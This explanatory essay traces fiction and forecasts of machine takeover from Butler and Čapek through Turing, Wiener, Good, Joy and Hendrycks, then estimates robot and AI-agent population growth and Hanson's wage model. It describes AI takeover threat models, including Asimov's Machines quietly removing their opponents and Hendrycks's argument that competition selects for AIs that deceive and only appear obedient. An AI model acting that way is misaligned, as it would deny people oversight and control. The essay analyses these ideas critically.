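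Byerley protests that mankind has then lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because economic forces, climate and war had always decided matters. Her argument is serious, and Byerley does not answer it well. People can study a drought or a slump and, with luck, learn to prevent the next one. The Machines can detect people who study them in order to end their control, and arrange for those people to lose their posts. Calvin treats the Machines' control as equivalent to that of the older forces, and whether their rule is acceptable depends largely on whether she is right.

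### Successors

In Campbell's earlier story "The Last Evolution" (1932), an alien invasion leaves Earth to the machines, without a revolt or a human decline. People and intelligent machines live together peacefully, human creativity complementing machine logic, until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a more intelligent machine to fight them, which leads to a better one still. The last two people console themselves that the machines are the children of men and will go on. By the time the last machine in the series drives off the invaders, its kind of mind is the only one left on Earth.

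Nobody in the story is dangerously dependent on anyone else, and only the invaders intend people to lose their place. Strictly speaking, the machines do not take power from people, who are already gone by then. S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) reaches a similar end without invaders. Machines in the far future stop needing human servicing and begin to design their own offspring, and mankind dies out. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of the book on which Taylor and Dorin based their survey, Wright thought that only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented this.

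### What the early writers left out

Taylor and Dorin found that the most prominent theme in this literature, from Butler to the 1950s, is the fear that machines will displace people as the dominant intelligent species. Most of the writers thought machines would inevitably grow more intelligent. Several imagined friendly cooperation between people and machines, but none seemed fully convinced that it would last. Wright, Campbell and later Philip K. Dick added machines that design their own successors, which speeds up the process. Many of the writers also wondered what people would do all day. Forster's characters exchange ideas, and those in Campbell's "The Machine" play games and fall in love.

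Of the works in the review, only Čapek's "engages significantly with the idea" that people might control how robots reproduce. Butler thought people could probably do this only by giving up technology altogether, as did the British scientist J. D. Bernal in a 1929 book of predictions.

The finding needs a little qualification, because Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and they quote one partial exception. Bernal remarked that people would not let artificial life evolve freely except in experiments, which is a form of control, though he says no more about it. Still, it is striking that nearly everyone who feared machines would multiply skipped the obvious question of who decides how many get made. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) shows one way people might give up that decision. Its killer robots become so dangerous that their designers can't go near them and leave them to reproduce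 alone.

### Robots as slaves

"Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, which The MIT Press Reader traces back to *rab*, a slave. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces the hope for such servants back to the *Iliad*, in which Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help at his forge. Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* argues that people who achieved a life of ease did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. If machines with minds now take that place, their revolt might be as justified as that of human slaves. According to Molinsky's podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, Howard University professor Gregory Hampton thinks the uprising story has more to do with anxieties over slavery than with machines.

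This reading, unlike economics, explains why authors so often make the machines angry. A slave-owner lives among people he needs and has wronged, and has good reason to fear them. The reading also raises the question of whether the machines might have a just complaint. Helena comes to Rossum's island to ask that, and the managers find the question very funny.

But the comparison with slavery assumes that the robots want to rebel, which is what most needs explaining. Unlike enslaved people, who want to be free from the start, Čapek's robots begin by wanting nothing, and the typist Sulla calmly agrees to let the staff cut her open. Somebody has to give them a will before they can rebel. Even then they don't ask for what a slave might. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* points out that they choose to annihilate people instead of fighting for equality or independence, and Radius says he wants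 to be the master of people.

Thinking only of masters and slaves also leaves out the workers whom the machines replace. Endersby (2022), in *Robots in Science Fiction*, starts the history of the robot in the 1830s with the "Iron Man", a self-acting spinning machine that British mill owners installed to stop strikes. The chemist Andrew Ure was delighted at the prospect of using it to teach labour "docility". The machine had no desires and never gained any power, but it gave the owners much more power over their spinners. Čapek included replaced workers in *R.U.R.*, where human workers stage the first uprising and are defeated by robots that other people have armed.

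The template may also matter outside fiction. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, count "uprising" among the common fears about AI. They argue that such perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when the perceptions are quite detached from the technology itself. In Forster's world, someone watching for resentful robots would have seen nothing wrong until the machine failed.

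| Mechanism | Story | Who depends on whom | What tips the balance | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | *R.U.R.* | People need robots for nearly all work; robots need people only for the formula | States arm the robots, and Gall gives a few of them a will | Yes, the robots |
| Revolt | *War with the Newts* | Newts need human goods; people want newt labour and trade | Newts run short of coastline, and no country stops selling to them | Yes, the newts' commander |
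| Drift | "The Machine Stops" | People need the Machine for everything | Nobody understands the whole Machine or can mend it | No |
| Drift | "The Machine" | People need the machine, which doesn't need them | People forget how to look after themselves | No, and the machine ends it by leaving |
| Guardianship | "With Folded Hands" | People become helpless after the humanoids take over | The inventor makes the directive impossible to change | Only the protection, not its results |
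| Guardianship | "The Evitable Conflict" | The world economy needs the Machines | The Machines remove their opponents from influence | Yes, the Machines, for humanity's good |
| Succession | "Shadows of the Coming Race" | Machines come to need nobody | Machines repair and reproduce themselves | No |
| Succession | "The Last Evolution" | People and machines help each other | Invaders attack, and machines design better machines | Only the invaders |

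## How did the story become a forecast, and how have the forecasts fared?

After the Second World War, some computer designers began to predict what novelists had imagined. The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had been fond of *Erewhon* since his youth. In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he assumed that thinking machines were possible. He expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take control in the way that *Erewhon* mentions.

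In a BBC broadcast that year, Turing gave no date for the danger but said that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He thought people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled as a species. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings, dismissed these passages as "comic-strip stuff". But Turing had made similar remarks every year since 1947, and like Butler he often joked about things he took seriously.

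Turing goes straight from machines being cleverer than people to machines being in charge. Unlike Butler, he doesn't explain why people would go on building machines that weakened them.

### Machines faster than their overseers

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 a large corporation asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices. He refused to help and wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union. In that letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he predicted "the factory without employees" and a critical level of unemployment within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war sped this up.

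Wiener knew his refusal would achieve little, because others would soon have the same ideas, so he offered to support the union in either of two policies. The union could try to suppress the technology, or it could help produce the machines and keep the profits for an organisation that served workers. Under the second policy, ownership would have replaced the leverage that workers were about to lose.

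In 1949 Wiener wrote an essay, *The Machine Age*, for *The New York Times*, which didn't print any of it until the journalist Markoff published excerpts in 2013. Wiener warns that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. He adds that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes". In a passage from his 1950 book, which Language Log's *AI panics* reprints, he extends the forecast to office workers, arguing that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar labour.

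Wiener made his best argument about control a decade later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The paper describes a program that learned to play checkers. It scored each possible move by factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then reviewed past games and changed the weight of each factor to fit the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer. He could in principle work out why it made any given move, but not before the game ended.

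Wiener thought this was a general problem, because an off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. He compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are. In another example, an owner sets a bottle factory to maximum production and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped it. People can lose control this way even when the machine has no desires and they keep the legal right to turn it off. Butler and Turing didn't describe this mechanism.

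Wiener also compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters, arguing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This argument is less convincing because, like the stories of robot slaves in revolt, it assumes that machines have aims of their own.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He was surely right that checkers programs want nothing, but Wiener needed only subsidiary intentions, because the bottle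 factory ruins its owner while doing exactly what follows from his instructions. Samuel's reply is also out of date in one respect, since engineers now train AI systems on examples and nobody writes most of the systems' rules in advance.

Wiener's unemployment forecast was half right. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in a first wave of automation that began in the 1960s. But overall unemployment rose far less than he had feared. He also passed on a more accurate forecast from friends, who expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. Bell Labs' machine Belle earned a master's rating 23 years later, in 1983.

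An interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men* asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand. He said they might, and that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

### The last invention

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he argued that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work. He thought the machines would determine whether this led to utopia or extermination, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people.

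Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this might happen. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, they could build one that matched a human baby, and with a little more, one that matched a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He expected overpopulation because the machines would cure diseases, and unemployment because they would design cheap robots. He hoped the machines would suggest solutions to both. He thought that if the Americans and the Russians each built one, the two machines would probably decide to merge, which might lead to world government.

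The version people still quote is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, which assumes away the problem that worries most of Good's readers.

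The argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would be fast. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. Then the total time is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

however many generations there are. But if each design problem is also twice as hard as the last, every generation takes two years and nothing explodes. Good's conclusion depends on ability growing faster than difficulty, and he gave no evidence for that. In 1962 he did admit that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it.

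Good considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. By 1970 he had moved the date to around 1993, which also passed without one. He was right about the method, though. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks.

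Parts of his feedback loop now also exist. AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. People still set the direction of the research, so the loop is not closed.

In a 1998 note quoted in James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good reconsidered the opening claim of his 1965 paper, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition, like the competition facing Butler's mill owner, would stop people from preventing a machine takeover.

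### Retirement on the robots' earnings

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw intelligent robots as humanity's children and was fairly cheerful about leaving the world to them. In *Mind Children* (1988) he put the brain's power at about ten trillion calculations a second. Extrapolating from the falling price of computing, he expected a supercomputer to reach that by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, with minds roughly comparable to a lizard's in 2010, a mouse's in 2020, a monkey's in 2030 and a person's in 2040.

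*Robot* also explains how people could lose out without a revolt. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes the central passage. When North and South America joined, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems replaced nearly all the southern marsupials. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Even if none wished people harm, robot firms would compete for matter, energy and space and push prices beyond what people could pay. The economist Robin Hanson has put related ideas about machine labour into a formal growth model.

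Moravec's remedy is for governments to tax the robot firms, which could support a retired humanity "in high style", perhaps for a long time, and to require the firms by law to be nice. This replaces Butler's condition that people stay profitable to the machines with a legal claim on what the machines earn. Like a pensioner's claim on a pension fund, it is good as long as courts will enforce it. Moravec still expected the robots to take our place in the end.

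Moravec's hardware forecast was too cautious. In 2017 a $699 graphics card could already do more than ten trillion simple calculations a second. His robots are late, since no general-purpose robot was doing most household chores in 2010 or 2020. He gave part of the explanation in *Mind Children*, where he pointed out that it is fairly easy to get computers to do well at checkers and intelligence tests, but hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

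Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, was more alarmed. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that economic incentives would drive automation, and that arms races would make military robots increasingly autonomous. Machines able to modify themselves might acquire something like a will to survive, and those that did would be harder to switch off. The book's blurb predicted robots with the brain power of a cat within five years and robots more intelligent than people in ten to fifty. The first prediction was wrong, and the period for the second ends in 2047.

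John Durant, reviewing the book for the *New Statesman*, objected that Warwick credited machines with motives. Warwick had written that the chess computer Deep Blue let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing who was the better player. Durant thought computers were expressions of human power, because "we use the machines; they don't use us". Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, answered that machines are man-made human organs. Their argument repeats the limb theory from *Erewhon* and has the same weakness.

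### An argument from a murderer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started to worry in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil and heard him argue that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made him more uneasy, especially one passage. When he turned the page, he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many more over 17 years, and one gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning" and felt he had to confront it.

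The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, people hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions bring better results, until running the system becomes too complicated for anyone to understand. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite keeps control. Everybody else is superfluous, and the elite may exterminate them, reduce their birth rate, or look after them like domestic animals. These cases correspond to takeover by drift and rule by the owners.

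The drift argument explains well why people would hand over decisions, since each step makes somebody better off, but it explains less well why they couldn't take any of them back. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's work can still get a second opinion or go to another hospital, and people who don't understand one machine might use another to check it. Kaczynski considers only switching everything off at once, much as Butler's treatise took away every tool, down to the knives. He needed to show that people would have no alternatives left before he could move from dependence on machines in general to obedience to particular ones.

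Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, found Joy's essay very disappointing and replied to it premise by premise, including the claim that people would drift into dependence on machines. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. His answer would not ease the worry about dependence, because people drift into it by getting used to each change.

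Joy was more worried about replication than about dependence. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He expected that by 2030 machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 would be available in quantity. Data-centre AI chips reached roughly that level for low-precision arithmetic in the early 2020s, through improvements in silicon rather than the molecular electronics he was counting on.

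Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, started from Darwin's theory, as Butler had, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power, and that selfish systems will usually outcompete altruistic ones.

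But cattle are docile because farmers bred them to be. Selection favours selfishness only if the people selecting are under too much pressure to choose otherwise or can't tell what they are choosing. Hendrycks thinks both could happen. A company racing its competitors may have to deploy whatever system wins, and a system that only appears obedient will pass a test of obedience. Hendrycks also thinks people could resist the process through careful design, limits on what the systems can do and institutions that reward cooperation. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a related gradual failure, in which machines pursue what people can measure instead of what people want.

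### Dates and mechanisms

| Forecast | Mechanism | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines outthink people, then take control | Within a thousand years, if at all | Machines surpass people at many intellectual tasks; no takeover |
| Wiener, 1949 | Automatic factories make workers not worth hiring | Crisis in 10 to 20 years | Many factory jobs went, but no lasting mass unemployment followed |
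| Wiener, 1960 | Machines act faster than people can understand and correct them | None for loss of control | The problem is real in fast automated systems; people still run the institutions that use them |
| Good, 1962 and 1965 | Machines design better machines | 1978; later, probably by 2000 | Both dates failed; AI does a growing share of AI research |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1999 | Robot firms outbid people for resources unless governments tax them | Computing power by 2010 and 2030; human-level robots by 2040 | Computing arrived early and robots are late; nobody has tested the tax |
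| Warwick, 1997 | Arms races, and machines that acquire a drive to survive | Cat-level robots by 2002; smarter than people by 2007–2047 | First date failed; second still open |
| Kaczynski, quoted by Joy, 2000 | People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | None | People delegate more, but can still reverse most of it |
| Joy, 2000 | Self-replicating technology gets out of hand | Enough computing power by 2030 | Computing arrived early; no self-replicating robots |
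| Hendrycks, 2023 | Competition selects for AIs that gain power | None | Competition is intense; developers still choose what to release |

The forecasters did best when they extrapolated the price of computing. They usually expected advances in what programs could do, and especially in robots, too early. But some famous predictions were too late. In 1952 Turing guessed that it would take at least a century for a machine to do well at his imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person on any subject. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Turing probably had a harder test in mind than a five-minute conversation, but his guess was still decades too late.

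Missing the date of 2000 doesn't refute Good's 1965 argument, which would be just as strong if he had written 2030, but it is a reason to trust his timing less. Wiener's unemployment forecast failed because his argument lacked a step. The machines came roughly when he said, and in car factories they did roughly what he said, but most of the displaced workers were still worth hiring for something else. He needed to show that machines would take the new jobs as well as the old ones, and in 1949 they couldn't. If they eventually can, his forecast might come true long after its deadline.

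The most important predictions in the table can't fail in this way, because they have no dates or very distant ones. Wiener in 1960, Kaczynski and Hendrycks didn't say when people would lose control, and Turing allowed a millennium. The successes on the list don't confirm these predictions either. Machines have become about as capable as the bolder forecasters expected, and have now proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, but this doesn't show that capable machines end up in charge.

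### Is 160 years of repetition evidence?

It is tempting to think that so many clever people can't all have been wrong, and just as tempting to think that a prophecy that has failed for 160 years is worthless. Both reactions treat the repetition as evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to check how much it is worth:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

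Here $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is new evidence. The last fraction compares how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Good would have approved of the method. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could change his mind.

Suppose that a thoughtful person is twice as likely to predict a machine takeover if one is coming than if one isn't. Ten people who reached that prediction independently would double the odds ten times, multiplying them by about a thousand. If nine of them got the idea from the first, the ten predictions together would only double the odds.

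The writers on machine takeover are much closer to the second case. Turing listed Butler's "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his best-known paper on machine intelligence, and E. M. Forster wrote an essay about *Erewhon* as a book that had influenced him. Wiener mentions Butler twice in his 1960 article. Good worked with Turing and cites him. Joy quotes Moravec and Kaczynski, whom he found through Kurzweil, and had read Asimov's robot stories as a teenager. In *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) told readers of *Fortune* that this fear had haunted the human race since its beginnings.

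Even the factor of two may be too high. Butler had no evidence about thinking machines, because none existed, and a frightening story can spread whether or not it is true. People are also more likely to remember the engineers who predicted doom than the ones who weren't worried.

Still, the later writers also added ideas of their own. Wiener's point about speed came from his work on control systems, and Good's feedback loop isn't in Butler. It makes more sense to count arguments than authors. If ten people say that competition forces everyone to adopt machines, they have made one argument, and a new reason why the off switch wouldn't help counts as another. The strength of each argument depends on its premises, not on who thought of it first.

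The absence of a takeover is weak evidence too. The main claim is that machines will come to rule once they can do nearly all the work, and for most of the past 160 years they could do only a small part of it. Believers and sceptics would both have expected no takeover under those conditions, so the last fraction in the formula is close to one. But the absence of an explosion by 2001 was strong evidence against Good's claim that it would probably come before 2000.

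This excuse weakens as machines improve. Software agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast now faces at least a partial test. If machines did most of the work for several decades and voters could still easily remove them from a ministry, believers in the forecast would have to be much less confident.

The fear's long history doesn't refute it either. Most people who avoid death cap mushrooms have never seen anyone die from eating one; they learned the fear from parents and books, and it is correct. But that warning came from people who did see the deaths. Nobody has seen a machine takeover, so the fact that people inherited this fear is no reason to keep it.

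### Who gave the machines their power?

Repetition could also influence what people build. The historian Jill Lepore's book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) follows the fantasy of government by machine from the science fiction of the 1860s to Silicon Valley. The introduction to her Scientific American interview, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, points out that robot stories usually skip how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. In an interview with Harvard FAS, Lepore asks who is pushing for machines to determine how government works.

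Lepore uses the term "Artificial State" for something she believes is replacing government by consent, in which people are subject to machines that belong to corporations, whose owners nobody elected. She traces it to the libertarianism of the early internet, especially a 1996 manifesto declaring cyberspace independent of governments. She accepts that governments can use computers well. The American census has used tabulating machines since the late nineteenth century, and she thinks such tools can help a state pay benefits and collect taxes. She also borrows the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's point that a robot pursuing one goal without remorse, whatever it destroys, behaves much like a modern corporation. Chiang sees no particular reason why real robots would act that way unless corporations made them do so.

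This fills a gap in most of the forecasts. Good and Moravec write as if machines just arrive, but somebody pays for each one and decides what it is for. It also shifts attention from a gradual takeover that nobody planned to rule by the machines' owners, where there is someone to vote against or sue. According to Penguin's summary of its 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the builders took their plans from science fiction. If so, the forecasters and the builders aren't independent either, and a prediction might come true partly because people kept making it.

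Lepore's question may have an unsatisfying answer, though, because naming the people responsible helps only if they could have acted differently and stayed in business, and Butler's mill owner couldn't. Chiang's comparison supports this worry as much as it counters it, because if competition makes corporations ruthless even though kind people work in them, it could do the same to corporations made up mostly of machines.

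The publisher also promises in its summary that everything destructive these builders have done can be undone. Lepore sees signs of this in local campaigns against data centres, the huge buildings that house AI computers, and says that voters of all parties have been removing officials who approve them. This is real power over machines, of the kind that a drifting society would have lost, but it extends to only one building at a time. A town that turns a data centre away can still use AI services from one elsewhere, and its officials may depend on those services as heavily as before.

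## How fast could a robot population grow, and what would human work then earn?

In 2025 the world's factories had about five million industrial robots at work, or one for every 1,640 people. That count, from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, covers programmable arms of the kind that weld car bodies. The total grew by 9 percent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 59 percent of them in China, but the figures imply that nearly a third of the new robots only replaced old ones. People far outnumber robots even in manufacturing, where the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 robots for every 10,000 employees. South Korea has the highest ratio, with roughly one robot for every nine workers.

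A broader definition of "robot" gives a much larger population. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners. Hardly anyone worries about these taking over, but they belong in the count because they do work a person would otherwise do.

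Humanoid robots get most of the attention, but there are few of them. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, up nearly 300 percent from a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure for the first three quarters as over 38,000. Nobody knows the exact number. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares Counterpoint's half-year count with 19,100 from another research firm and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese makers. More than 60 percent of the robots in Counterpoint's half-year count went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Factories and warehouses took 18 percent, or about 4,000 machines.

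To see how long robots would take to match the human population of about 8.2 billion, let $g$ be their yearly growth rate. The number of years is

$$n = \frac{\ln(8.2\text{ billion} / 5\text{ million})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At the current growth rate of 9 percent, it would take 86 years. At 10 percent it would take 78, and if the stock doubled every year, about 11. The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate. If the stock doubled every year, starting with 50 million robots instead of five million would save only about three years.

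### Robots that build robots

So it matters a great deal whether robots could double every year. Suppose that building one robot, along with its share of the mines, factories and power lines needed to make it, takes 80,000 hours of robot work. A robot that runs nearly around the clock works about 8,000 hours a year. If robots did nothing but build robots, and none wore out, the population would grow by 10 percent a year. If building one took only 8,000 hours, the population would double every year.

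*The industrial explosion*, a 2025 analysis from the research organisation Forethought, estimates growth at roughly the faster of these speeds and describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers so well that physical output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories and robots together can copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. The third stage is much more speculative and relies on nanotechnology, machines that build things at a very small scale.

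AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also arrives at yearly doubling, using input-output tables, the US government's record of what every industry buys from every other. These tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of the same. They can be used to calculate how fast these industries could grow by reinvesting their output if machines do all the work. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast episode about the same method, puts the doubling time at roughly a year even with heavy regulation.

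The calculation assumes that robots can already do every physical job, which they can't. The growth rate also depends on how much of their output is reinvested in growth. In the example above, robots that spent half their hours cooking, cleaning and nursing would add only half as many new robots a year. People presumably want robots to cook and clean, so they would have a reason to accept slower growth. Forethought's episode argues that competition makes this restraint unstable, which is the problem Butler's mill owner had with his steam engines.

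Until robots can build robots, people have to build them. Denain and Rivière worked out how quickly ordinary engineers and factory workers could increase production if humanoids suddenly became good at most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if everyone hurries, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. The world makes about three million reducers of the planetary type a year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year.

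Reducer makers can expand, though. If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At 10 million a year, making 8.2 billion would take 820 years, so the number of factories would have to keep growing too.

American fighter plane production grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and by a factor of 2.8 each year during it. Output of a complicated machine can therefore more than double every year for a while, at least when a government can order car factories to make it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government funding.

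Electricity would become a problem later. If each of 8.2 billion robots drew 500 watts continuously, they would use about 36,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole world now generates. If the robot population doubled every year, half of that supply, about 18,000 terawatt-hours, would have to be added in the final year. The world currently adds about 1,000 terawatt-hours of generation a year. Forethought's episode argues that scarce raw materials are no hard barrier and treats thermodynamics as the ultimate speed limit. That may be right, but the need for power stations, mines and grid connections could slow growth long before it reaches that limit.

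### Agents without bodies

Computing power, rather than the supply of gears, limits the number of software agents. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, estimates how many people's work OpenAI's models could do on the company's hardware, counting only tasks the models could already handle.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the model GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so the model's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, and by that measure its output would equal the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a range from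 400,000 to 300 million. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how many of a machine's tokens equal an hour of a person's work.

The computing hardware that runs these workers is growing much faster than the stock of factory robots. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI also reports that the amount added each quarter now doubles about every nine months. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, its 7 million digital workers would become 8.2 billion in about six and a half years.

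However, at the same efficiency this would take more than a thousand times as much computing power, and companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year building it. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth.

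Doubling in five years means growing only about 15 percent a year. If the agency is right, the agent population can keep tripling only if each unit of electricity does far more work. This is possible, because better software has cut costs quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

### Hanson's model

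Machines have multiplied for two centuries while wages mostly rose, because better machines made most workers more valuable. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, explains how the same process could later make wages fall. His simplest model starts from a standard equation for what an economy produces:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the general level of technology, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is other capital such as factories and training. Labour, $L$, is human work, $H$, plus work by machines intelligent enough to replace people, $U$. The exponents determine how much each input matters. Because the inputs multiply one another, more of one makes the others more valuable.

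At first, intelligent machines cost too much to build, so $U$ is zero. The wage is then $\alpha Y/H$, which rises with output per person. Cheaper computers increase output and therefore wages, so machines complement workers in this period.

Once a machine that can replace a worker becomes cheap enough, investors start building them. They continue until a worker costs the same as a machine:

$$w = (I - g_P)\,P$$

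A worker who can do only what a machine does can't earn more than the cost of owning the machine for a year, so $w \le (I - g_P)P$, where $w$ is the yearly wage, $P$ is the price of the machine, $I$ is the interest rate, and $g_P$ is the yearly rate at which the price changes, which is negative when it falls. For example, if a machine costs $100,000, interest is 5 percent and the price falls by 30 percent a year, the worker can earn at most about $35,000. A year later the machine costs $70,000, and the most the worker can earn is $24,500.

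Hanson then calculates how fast the economy grows:

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \tilde{\alpha}\,g_H - \tilde{\gamma}\,g_P}{1 - \beta - \tilde{\gamma}}$$

Each $g$ is a yearly growth rate. He assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. He sets $\beta$ at 0.5. Before intelligent machines, people's weight in production, $\tilde{\alpha}$, is 0.25, and the weight of computers, $\tilde{\gamma}$, is 0.02. Afterwards people's weight drops to zero and computers have all 0.27:

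$$\text{before: } \frac{0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.015 + 0.02 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.02} \approx 4.3\%$$

$$\text{after: } \frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} \approx 45\%$$

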